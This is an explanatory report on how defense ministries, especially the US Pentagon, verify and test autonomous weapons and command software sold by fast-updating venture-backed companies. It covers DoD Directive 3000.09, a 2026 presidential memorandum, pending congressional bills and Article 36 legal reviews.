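# Verifying the Behavior of Autonomous Military Systems Bought from Fast-Moving Vendors

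## The systems, the companies that sell them, and what "intended behavior" means

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, boats, munitions and command programs in which software makes decisions that a pilot, helmsman or staff officer would otherwise make, such as where to go, what an object in a camera image is, and sometimes whether to strike it. Limited versions, such as homing torpedoes, date from the Second World War, and warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since around 1980. In newer systems, trained AI models make many of these decisions, and many of the sellers are young, venture-funded companies that release new code every few weeks. A defense ministry that buys such a system has to establish that it does what commanders intend and nothing they have forbidden, and then determine how much of that finding still holds after the next update. The US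 Department of Defense, or Pentagon (which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025), has the best-documented rules and failures of any buyer.

### What armed forces are buying

For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", according to Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it includes remote-controlled drones and leaves out AI inside other weapons.

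Strike drones are the systems militaries buy in the largest numbers. Some fly straight at a target a person has picked, while loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Most of these drones are barely autonomous. A single drone can occupy three to six people, and most models are useless once jamming cuts the radio link. Armies want software that can complete a strike on its own largely for these reasons. Target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, but it also calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous". Because use of the term is inconsistent, a buyer does better to ask which decisions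 the software makes.

Interceptors, which may be small missiles or drones themselves, destroy incoming drones. They are in demand because so many drones attack. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in Russia's campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. No crew can weigh each shot in a large raid, so the case for automatic engagement is strong, although friendly aircraft use the same sky.

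The Texas company Saronic makes three uncrewed boats, the 24-foot Corsair, the 52-foot Mirage and the 180-foot Marauder (Seapower, *Saronic's Mirage USV Hits the Water*, 2026). Three Corsairs took part in strikes on Iranian naval infrastructure at Bandar Abbas in July 2026. The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside crewed fighters. Toh and Ayoub put the planned spending on them at $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. In tests in October 2026, software from the California company Shield AI carried out directions from an F-22 pilot and, separately, coordinated several of the uncrewed jets as a team.

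Command software sits above all of these. It merges sensor feeds into one picture, proposes targets and assigns craft to tasks. Examples are Lattice, from the California company Anduril, and the Maven Smart System, from the data company Palantir, on which the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. People disagree about whether such software is itself a weapon. Under the Pentagon's autonomy directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or kinds of target, that an operator has selected. People tend to apply these terms to the object that explodes, but CSIS argues that they should also cover command software, because the decision to strike is moving there. For a buyer, the argument is persuasive even while people still approve the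 targets, because a drone that works perfectly will still carry out a bad assignment.

The software is also less tied to particular hardware than the list above suggests. Anduril first used Lattice in surveillance towers on the Mexican border and now runs it in drones and in a prototype headset for soldiers. A new version can therefore change how several different kinds of machines behave on the same day.

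### How the new sellers differ from traditional contractors

Lockheed Martin, RTX and the other large traditional contractors, or "primes", mostly build what a government has ordered. The ministry writes a requirement, pays for the development, checks the result against the requirement and then buys in quantity. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in July 2026 that major US weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability (cited in Osmonbekov, *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’*, 2026).

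Venture-backed companies decide for themselves what to build, develop it with investors' money, and then offer the ministry a product that already exists. Palmer Luckey and other technology entrepreneurs founded Anduril in 2017 to work this way. Shield AI sells a surveillance drone and Hivemind, a program that flies aircraft, and is building a pilotless fighter jet called the X-BAT. Germany's Helsing makes strike drones and AI software for combat aircraft.

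Saronic's Marauder is a clear example of this model, because the Navy evaluated an existing vessel whose design it had not ordered. Saronic took the Marauder from first design to the water in under a year, then entered a Navy competition for commercially mature vessels. There the Marauder ran more than 140 test scenarios in eight days of continuous operation, without failure by the company's own account. Schuler reports in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2026) that the Navy awarded Saronic a fixed-price production contract in September 2026.

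These companies also keep developing their systems after delivery. Much like commercial software firms, they collect data from a product in use and send out improved versions, each of which is a release. Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele, told a conference in November 2026 that his company can iterate faster because no pilot's life is at risk in its tests. His point is true of the danger to test crews, but it has no bearing on the people below an armed aircraft in service. Osmonbekov's article also compares Steele's forecast of less than two years from conception to first flight with the 23 years that the F-35 fighter took from contract to full-rate production. The comparison makes Shield AI look better because the two periods end at different milestones.

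The seller also pays for most of the early evidence. Saronic tests at a site in Galveston that it paid for, and it reports more than 350,000 nautical miles and 55,000 hours of testing for the autonomy technology that its boats share, figures that Bahtic repeats in *Saronic to develop autonomous logistics vessel for US Marine Corps* (2026). These totals combine different boats, so a buyer cannot tell from them how many hours were spent testing the version of the code on the boat it receives.

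In practice the two groups overlap. The Pentagon has given Saronic a prototype agreement for a Marine Corps supply vessel, and Anduril holds Air Force contracts to develop drone wingmen. Fortune (2025) reported that primes had begun to pilot Hivemind in their own experimental aircraft, and the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls entered the same Navy competition as Saronic. A buyer learns more about a purchase from who paid for the development, who wrote the specification and how often the code changes than from the age of the company.

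### The size of the business

Venture capitalists invested a record $37.9 billion in defense technology across 269 deals in the third quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook data in Garfinkle's *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (2026). That was 117.5 percent more than in the second quarter, which implies about $17.4 billion for April to June. Yet Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) reports only $14.6 billion for all of January to May. The sources apparently define the sector differently, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single total. Investment in European companies is growing from a smaller base and reached a record $7.4 billion in 2026, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026).

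An October 2026 share sale valued Anduril at about $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May (Dina, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, 2026). Shield AI reached a $28.8 billion valuation in November, although the new funding depends on its completing the purchase of the radar maker Echodyne (Stanciuc, *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*, 2026). Shield AI had forecast revenue of more than $540 million for the year (Mathews, *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*, 2026). Helsing was valued at $18 billion in July, according to a Chinese finance portal's digest of foreign press reports (CFi.CN, *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧*, 2026).

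Toh and Ayoub analyzed procurement records and found that Anduril had $912 million in US defense contract revenue in fiscal 2025, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin. Anduril's total revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, and investors value the company at about 41 times that. *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) puts Lockheed's value at $130 billion in July 2026, less than twice its defense contract revenue. Anduril's valuation makes sense only if its sales grow very quickly, which gives the company a strong reason to want its products in service soon.

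A buyer also cannot treat investors' enthusiasm as a sign that the products work. Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner in a venture firm, told Garfinkle that many new investors go by who invested in the last round, without closely examining what a company can do.

The government's plans have grown as well. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that buys drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Congress may not approve the full amount, but the Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the command is expected to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

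### Verification, validation and behavioral assurance

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a system matches its specification. Validation means checking that the system also does what its users need in real conditions. For example, if a patrol boat's specification calls for detecting steel ships at two nautical miles and the boat does so, it passes verification. But it fails validation if its users need it to patrol a strait full of wooden fishing craft, which the specification doesn't cover, and it can't detect them.

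Both activities aim at behavioral assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will act as intended, and will not act in forbidden ways, under stated operating conditions. These conditions are the range of weather, terrain, targets, interference and enemy action that the claim of assurance covers, and without them the claim is too vague to test.

A ministry that buys a finished product has to rely much more on validation than one that wrote the specification itself. Verification compares a product with its specification, so when the seller wrote the specification, verification establishes only that the product fits the seller's description, not that it matches what the ministry wanted. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always has the data for validation, because so many of the systems are proprietary.

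### Three claims about one drone

Suppose a company sells a loitering drone with a camera and an on-board model that recognizes armored vehicles. The operator draws a boundary on a map and launches the drone, which circles for up to an hour. When the model recognizes an armored vehicle, the drone dives on it without waiting for approval. It must never attack an ambulance, and it must stay inside the boundary. While the radio link holds, the operator can watch the camera feed and call off an attack. The company sends a new software release every two weeks, or 26 a year.

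To say that this drone behaves as intended is to make three separate claims.

- **The task claim:** it finds and hits armored vehicles often enough to be worth having.
- **The prohibition claim:** it does not attack ambulances or cross the boundary.
- **The control claim:** people can supervise it and stop it.

The task claim is the easiest to support because successes are visible and frequent enough to count, and the seller is keen to demonstrate them. The prohibition claim concerns something that should not happen. For example, a hundred flights without an attack on an ambulance are weak evidence for it if ambulances were rarely in view.

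The control claim concerns people and radios as much as software, because it depends on what the operator sees, how long the dive lasts and whether a stop command arrives. CSIS points out that a June 2026 presidential memorandum requires "controllability" of military AI, meaning the ability to monitor outcomes and take corrective action. Armies want autonomy in the loitering drone because jamming cuts the radio link, but the stop command travels over that same link. The buyer therefore has to decide whether the drone carries on, flies home or ditches when the link fails, and has to test that behavior too. Supervision can also get worse while the equipment works. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators who check the targets an AI system proposes may become too willing to accept them.

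There is also a trade-off between the claims. The model scores each vehicle, and the drone attacks those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold spares more ambulances but misses more tanks. The harm done at a given threshold depends on where the drone flies. Suppose that, wherever it is used, the model correctly flags 95 percent of armored vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of all others. Over a column of 100 armored vehicles and 10 trucks, it produces an average of 95 correct flags and 0.1 wrong ones. Over a road with 10 armored vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it produces an average of 9.5 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

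### Why a trained model is harder to specify than written rules

Ordinary code handles the boundary. A programmer writes a rule that computes the distance to the line and turns the drone back if it will reach the line within a set number of seconds. A reviewer can read the rule, list the cases it covers and test each one. The rule can still fail if an enemy feeds the drone a false satellite position, but the reviewer knows where to look for such failures.

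Nobody can write a comparable rule that defines "armored vehicle" by pixel brightness. Developers instead collect images, have people label them, and run a training process that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels. The labeled images therefore largely serve as the specification, and armed forces spend accordingly. Toh and Ayoub report that the US Army has spent more than $100 million since 2021 on labeling by one company, Scale AI.

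A set of examples has serious gaps as a specification. Some armies carry their wounded in tracked ambulances built on the hull of a troop carrier, so the vehicle is both armored and an ambulance. A written requirement can state which fact prevails, but the model will follow whatever its training images happened to favor, and if they included no such vehicle, its answer is unpredictable. The model may also have learned to rely on something that merely accompanied tanks in the images, such as churned mud, and a reviewer cannot discover this by reading its internal values.

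The difference matters more when the software is updated. Suppose release 14 of the drone's software missed too many vehicles in snow, and the company retrains the model on winter images for release 15. The boundary code is unchanged, so the old boundary tests probably still count, provided that the new model does not slow down the computer it shares with that code. The old recognition tests may not apply to release 15, because retraining can change any of the model's internal values, including those that kept it from mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier in summer.

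## What the US autonomy directive requires

The main US rule on weapons like the loitering drone is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an order from the Pentagon's leadership to the rest of the Department of Defense. It binds the armed services and the officials who buy for them, but it is not a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It affects a company only through what its military customer asks for.

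On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. No new version had appeared in public by early December, and Vincent mentions none in a December 2 report on the Pentagon's plans for its drone forces. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest published version, and presumably the one in force, since the Pentagon made both the original and the 2023 revision public.

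Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy, as Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledges in an otherwise critical review. An analysis in Lawfare found that the 2023 revision clarified the original without changing much of its substance. Human Rights Watch complained that the Pentagon had kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous.

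### Which weapons it covers

The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It does not cover cyber tools, unarmed craft, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers all the way to the target, or any system that is not a weapon.

The directive excludes unarmed craft, which matters when a company runs one program on many machines. Its navigation software can go through years of releases on an unarmed surveillance drone and come under the directive only when someone arms the drone. It is less clear whether the directive covers command software. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary and does not settle whether a program that proposes targets to people is part of a weapon system.

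Under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. The usual shorthand, that a person chooses the "kind" of target, is too loose, because selecting a general class of target or even a single model of tank does not qualify. The loitering drone attacks any armored vehicle it finds inside a boundary, so it is an autonomous weapon, even though its operator can watch and call off an attack.

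However, the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by intent, as one *intended* to engage only targets the operator selected. This includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. The same drone could therefore count as semi-autonomous if its operators sent it only against a tank column they had already found. The directive limits this flexibility by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. A software update that enables an autonomous mode can thus move a weapon into the stricter category without changing its hardware.

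### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

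At the first review, officials must verify that the weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment. The weapon must also be designed to complete its attacks within the time and area the operator intends, and otherwise to break off or obtain further input. Its method of choosing targets must account for risks to everything that is not a target. There must also be a preliminary legal review and plans for testing.

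By the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and demonstrations must have shown that trained people can exercise judgment through its controls. The full legal review must be complete, and a monitoring regime must be in place to catch changes in surroundings, data or use that could lead to failures.

The first review suits a traditional program better than a purchase from a venture-backed company. Formal development begins at a set point in the Pentagon's process, after a preliminary design review. A company that has built its drone with investors' money is past that point before the Pentagon gets involved. The directive requires both reviews when the department develops a weapon and then fields it, so a finished product apparently needs only the second. Senior officials would then not see the design until it had become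 expensive to change.

Fielding means any operational use, including the use of prototypes, as opposed to tests, exercises and experiments. So a unit that takes a drone into combat cannot avoid the second review by calling that use an experiment.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
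- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does

"Operator-supervised" means that a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Many drone interceptors fit the second group. The loitering drone fits none of the groups, because it goes out to attack.

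These exemptions depend on how a weapon is used, so a commander needs specific approval before sending a base's interceptors to hunt targets elsewhere. The directive also calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. Most importantly for verification, exempt weapons skip only the senior reviews and are still subject to the testing rules.

According to Breaking Defense, the revised directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive either or both reviews in cases of "urgent military need." This power does not extend to the section on testing. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. Congress has added some scrutiny through a policy on autonomous weapons waivers, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the notable parts of the fiscal 2026 defense act. The Emerging Technology Observatory's summary says the secretary must notify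 the defense committees within 30 days of a waiver and give the reason, the system involved and the expected duration. A classified annex may hold the details, so the public may learn little about how often the Pentagon uses this power.

### What the directive demands after a change

The directive's testing rules fill a single page and apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however it was bought and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it. Each weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing, including a search for unanticipated behavior.

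For changes after the initial operational test, the directive sets out a sequence:

1. The service collects data from the system, and every further change goes through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. This is in effect a regression test, although the directive does not use the term. Testers should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.
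2. The testing has to identify any new operating states. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system".
3. Each new or revised state gets its own additional tests, as the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) directs.
4. If the change alters how the system can move from one state to another, it may need a new operational test of the whole system.

The service must also monitor for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. This covers cases where the code stays the same but the enemy starts to disguise its vehicles.

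Suppose, for example, that the loitering drone has five operating states: transit, search, dive, return and ditch. There are 20 possible moves from one state to another, and the ones the software allows are recorded in what the directive calls a state transition matrix. The software might allow a move from search to dive but not from return to dive, so that a drone on its way home never attacks. If a release adds a sixth state, in which the drone lands and waits for a target, the number of possible moves rises to 30, and testers have to find out which of the 10 new ones the software allows. The rule works well here because it directs testers to exactly what the programmers changed.

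It works much less well for release 15, which the company retrained on winter images. The drone still has the same five states and the same matrix entries. Retraining changes which vehicles cause the drone to move from search to dive, and neither the list of states nor the matrix records that. On a narrow reading, release 15 contains no new or revised state and needs no additional tests under steps three and four, although it may now mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. On a broad reading, the "vector" that reflects the system's status includes the model's internal values, so every retraining revises the states, and all 26 releases in a year may need their own tests.

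Step one involves a similar choice, because the glossary does not define "critical safety feature". The boundary code is obviously one, but a company could argue that the recognition model is part of the drone's performance, not its safety. The better reading is that the model's ability to avoid attacking ambulances also counts. The directive's stated aim is to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. In a drone that chooses its own targets, the recognition model is the main protection against such an engagement.

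A separate rule requires a new senior review when a modified weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The table applies both rules to four successive releases.

| Release | Check of safety features | Extra tests of operating states | New senior review |
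|---|---|---|---|
| 15: model retrained on winter images | Yes | Only on the broad reading | If the approval did not cover snow |
| 16: clearer battery display for the operator | Yes, but it can be brief | No | No |
| 17: drone keeps searching after it loses the radio link, instead of flying home | Yes | Yes, perhaps of the whole system | Probably, if the approval assumed a return |
| 18: fuel trucks added to the targets | Yes | Only on the broad reading | Yes, unless the approval covered them |

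The answers in the last column depend on how the first approval was worded. A company benefits from a broad approval, such as "military vehicles in all weather", because later releases will fall within it. The officials should want a narrow approval, tied to the conditions that the tests covered.

The rule compares an updated weapon with the version officials approved, not with the previous release. This helps the buyer, because twenty small changes can add up to a substantial difference. But the directive does not define how large a difference must be to count as substantial, and it lets the service that owns the drone decide whether to resubmit it. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise a service on request.

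The sequence starts only after initial operational testing, which a drone sent to units after a short demonstration may never have formally undergone. The directive also does not explicitly require the tests to finish before a release reaches units. If testing takes three weeks and a new release comes out every two weeks, release 16 will already be flying when the results for release 15 arrive. How much testing follows also depends on DOT&E. A later section covers its staff and budget.

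The directive also requires testers to show, before fielding, that the system can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This is sensible, since a buyer who discovers that a drone attacks ambulances wants a fix within days. But a correction can break something else, and the more urgent it is, the less time there is to check.

### Appropriate human judgment

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a person to approve each strike. The glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Liang points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

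There is a reasonable case for leaving open how much human judgment the directive requires. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can exercise judgment only in advance, by deciding when to switch the defenses on. A drone crew hunting trucks over several hours has time to look at each one. A single rule for both would either prevent the ship from defending itself in time or let the drone crew attack trucks without looking at each one.

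The directive gives testers no way to measure whether an operator has exercised enough judgment. The loitering drone's operator draws a boundary and presses launch. Over an empty front line, that may be enough judgment. Over the road with 1,000 civilian vehicles, where more than half of the model's positive identifications were wrong, it seems clearly too little. But the software and the operator's actions are identical in both places, and the directive has no criterion for distinguishing the two cases. It also puts no number on "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the directive leaves the numbers to be set elsewhere.

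Critics disagree about how much of the vocabulary needs to change. Human Rights Watch considers several of the 2023 amendments to the definitions a step backward. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms. CSIS wants the definitions to cover command software. Most of this debate is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. What counts as a substantial change has received far less attention, though it matters at least as much for a weapon whose software changes every two weeks.

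### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump's order of June 5 is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It requires the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 and then review it every year. Annual review would suit the technology better than the gap of more than ten years between the first two versions. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, but the memorandum gives little other guidance on what it should contain.

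Under that policy, agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines all four words:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
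- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability**, as noted earlier, is the ability to monitor outcomes and take corrective action.

Separating reliability from robustness is useful because a buyer needs evidence of both. If the Pentagon approves the loitering drone for clear weather, reliability concerns its hit rate on clear days, and robustness concerns what it does when fog comes in. A test plan limited to the approved conditions would supply evidence only of reliability.

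The memorandum's definition of controllability is weak, because someone who reads the flight logs the next morning and grounds the fleet has monitored outcomes and taken corrective action. The 2023 directive sets a higher standard for an operator-supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the new directive replaced that standard with the memorandum's definition, the stop command in the drone example could arrive too late and the drone would still qualify as controllable. Steerability suits a language model, whose behavior its developers shape through training and instructions, but it is far from obvious how a tester would measure it in a drone. None of the four definitions includes a threshold.

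The measurements might come from another part of the memorandum. The defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. These are to include methods for "sustainment", the upkeep of a system after delivery, which includes updates. The science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before any publication, and parts may stay classified, so companies could have to meet a standard that outside researchers cannot examine. The National Security Agency's expertise is in codes and computer security, so methods developed under its lead may deal better with tampering than with errors such as a model confusing two vehicles in snow. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range,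 if Congress provides the money. A separate clause covers vendors' power to alter or disable what they have sold.

### Speed and its critics

In the memorandum, Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to maintain "rigorous oversight". The argument for speed has force, because soldiers can also die when a review delays a good weapon, such as a working interceptor, and nobody counts those deaths.

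In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the revision speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His office published some of the letter's six questions, which he wanted answered by June 26. One is how the new text will prevent friendly fire. Another is whether the Pentagon has studied the possibility of an enemy provoking an accident with an autonomous weapon to make an allied government withdraw American rights to use its bases or airspace.

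These objections are harder for a defense secretary to dismiss than a general moral appeal, because they concern military effectiveness. An accident on an ally's territory could lead the ally to restrict access that was worth more than the weapon. Gallego is concerned about what a revision might remove, but a quick revision could also add a clear rule for retrained models, for example.

The administration's case is weakest on this directive. The memorandum names no weapon that the directive delayed. The 2023 text bans no category of weapon, exempts the defensive systems that have the least time to react, and allows waivers in an emergency. To justify loosening it, the Pentagon would have to show that senior review still delays useful weapons, which it could do by publishing how long the reviews take. Testing probably takes longer than the senior officials' decisions, and even without the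 directive, the Pentagon would have to test a weapon to learn whether it works.

### What Congress has proposed

A later administration can rewrite the directive, and some senators want to put its contents into law through the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee approved the defense policy bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

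Coons and Reed's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), copies much of the directive, including its sequence of tests after a change, and would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Some of its changes to the directive would make the rules stricter. Review would start before prototyping and cover AI capabilities as well as weapons, although an exception for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" makes it unclear whether command software would be reviewed.

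Other changes in the bill would loosen the directive. The under secretary for research and engineering would conduct both reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only before fielding, so the under secretary for policy would lose a veto. Each verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". The loitering drone would have 78 releases in that time. The last release could rely on a review of the first if someone judged the two substantially similar, and the bill's review provisions set no test for similarity. The expiry date would improve on the directive in one way, because the directive never requires a second review of a weapon that its owner considers unchanged.

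The bill's exemptions also go further than the directive's. The directive exempts supervised interceptors from the senior reviews but not from the testing rules. The bill applies its testing rules only to systems that its general policy covers, and it removes exempt interceptors from that policy. Read literally, it would free them from the statutory duty to test after a change. This may be a drafting accident, but the gap matters because interceptors are among the weapons that change fastest.

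The bill also does not define appropriate human judgment. Its two "levels" of judgment are actually levels of risk, one for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail and one for weapons that pose moderate to high risk. The bill does not specify what a person must see, decide or approve at either level.

The committee's text is more concrete. According to Liang, it would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The records would help anyone comparing two releases, because they would show why each selected its targets. Manual control would be harder to maintain when communications are jammed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the text would essentially ban lethal force without appropriate human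 judgment, the same undefined phrase.

The committee would also create an incident repository for data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be the bill's most valuable provision for verifying that a drone does not attack ambulances. Suppose a drone starts to dive on an ambulance and the operator calls it off. Because no harm was done, the crew may not tell anyone outside the unit. If the incident is recorded in the repository, testers can add the scenario to the regression tests for every later release, and other services that use the same model can learn of the fault. The repository's value would depend on whether units report their own near misses, which people in any organization are reluctant to do.

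The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but with less detail on each. The section titles listed by the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor include a "test and evaluation repository" with regional test hubs, and "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels.

Neither version had become law by early December 2026, as far as the public record shows. The full House passed its bill, but by mid-October only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A July 14 motion to open debate in the Senate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The two chambers would still have to agree on one text, and they could drop the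 incident repository in that negotiation.

The delay also affects the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the Senate bill would make the commander of a new robotics command the main authority for operational tests of autonomous systems. The commander would be responsible both for getting drones into use and for judging whether they work. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to confer with Congress on the command's powers by December 31, and that the officials setting it up have written that the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress passes no legislation. The 2023 directive assigns the testing of autonomous weapons to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. If the new command will buy and test drones itself, the overdue update will have to establish who checks its work.

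## Legal weapons reviews and the rules of other countries

Both senior reviews in the US autonomy directive rely on a lawyer's opinion that the weapon is lawful. Most other countries have a treaty duty to obtain one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews.

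### What Article 36 requires of a buyer

A ministry that buys a finished drone has to start its review when it first considers the purchase. It cannot rely on the company's assurance that the weapon is lawful, or on another government's review. Britain, for example, reviews equipment that an ally already has in service. Buchan explains that sellers' impressive claims about accuracy may turn out to be wrong, and that the buyer may plan to use the weapon in a way the seller never considered.

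The treaty lets each state choose its reviewers. They can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. They don't have to be engineers, but they must understand the training process and the test results, so they may need to question the company's staff. Most states keep their reviews secret, which leaves outsiders little way to tell how rigorous the reviews are.

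Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs in this category because they suggest people and buildings as targets, even though humans make the final decisions. The UK government (2016) requires legal review of software that processes target data. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A command program that proposes targets could therefore need a legal review in the UK but not in the United States, unless American lawyers considered it an integral part of a weapon.

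### The evidence a lawyer needs

A reviewer first checks whether a specific rule bans the weapon, then applies the general rules of war. Attackers must direct each attack at a military target, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a state does not have to foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

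Whether an attack complies with these rules depends on circumstances that a reviewer cannot know in advance. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't fully know them either, because the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). A useful review therefore has to set conditions for the weapon's use. Buchan imagines an armed uncrewed vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. Under Australia's guide to legal reviews, reviewers can find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

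To write such conditions, a lawyer needs separate test results for each kind of weather, terrain and traffic, not just an average. If a fifth of the test cases were in fog, a loitering drone that wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles overall could wrongly flag 0.5 percent on clear days and 3 percent in fog.

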